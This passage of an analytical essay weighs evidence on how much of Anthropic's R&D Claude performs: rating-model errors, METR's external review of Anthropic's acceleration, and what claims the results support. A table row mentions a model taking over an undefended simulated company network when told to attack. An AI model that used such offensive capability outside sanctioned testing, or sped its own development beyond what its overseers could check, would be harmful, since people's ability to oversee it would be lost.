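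The measured share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on how well the rating models distinguish "leads" from "collaborates". Mint reports that more than 90% of the work is at one of those two levels, so if Claude leads 26%, it must be collaborating on at least 64%. But if the true shares were 19% led and 71% collaborative, and the rating models mistook one in ten collaborative tasks for ones that Claude led, the measured share would also be 26%. If they mistook one in five, a true share of only 10% would produce the same figure. They could also make the opposite mistake, in which case 26% would be too low.

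The February figure makes large errors less likely. If Claude was already collaborating on half the work then, mistaking one in ten of those collaborative tasks for led ones would have produced a figure of about 5%, but the reported figure was less than 1%. This comparison helps only if Anthropic used the same rating method in both months, its staff described their work in the same way, and collaborative tasks were as easy to confuse with led ones in February as in August. The increase is therefore more credible than the exact level.

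A high figure helps Anthropic advertise Claude as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and it also supports the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the models' ratings, which would settle much of the doubt about the boundary.

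METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's other internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no problem with how the company presented its evidence, but recommended that staff surveys use larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options.

In November METR published a separate investigation, for which Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and says METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the acceleration.

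METR's finding makes it more likely that Claude does a substantial part of the work. It doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because Claude could speed up research a lot by collaborating on nearly everything and leading very little.

Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed some of the key evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR, which saw more of the evidence than they can. That is better than relying on Anthropic alone, though Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

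### Wording the claim

A claim should state the conditions that produced the result. For each of the three results, the left column gives the strongest claim it supports, and the right column gives a tempting claim it doesn't support.

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra can solve some significant open Erdős problems: it settled two of 68 with computer-checked proofs, at under $300 each. | GPT-6 Astra can't solve the other 66 problems. |
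| Claude Mythos Preview can take over a small, undefended simulated company network without human help, once testers give it access and tell it to attack. | Claude Mythos Preview can break into well-defended companies. |
| Anthropic's models, working from its internal records, rated 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as led by Claude under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. | Claude does a quarter of Anthropic's research on its own. |
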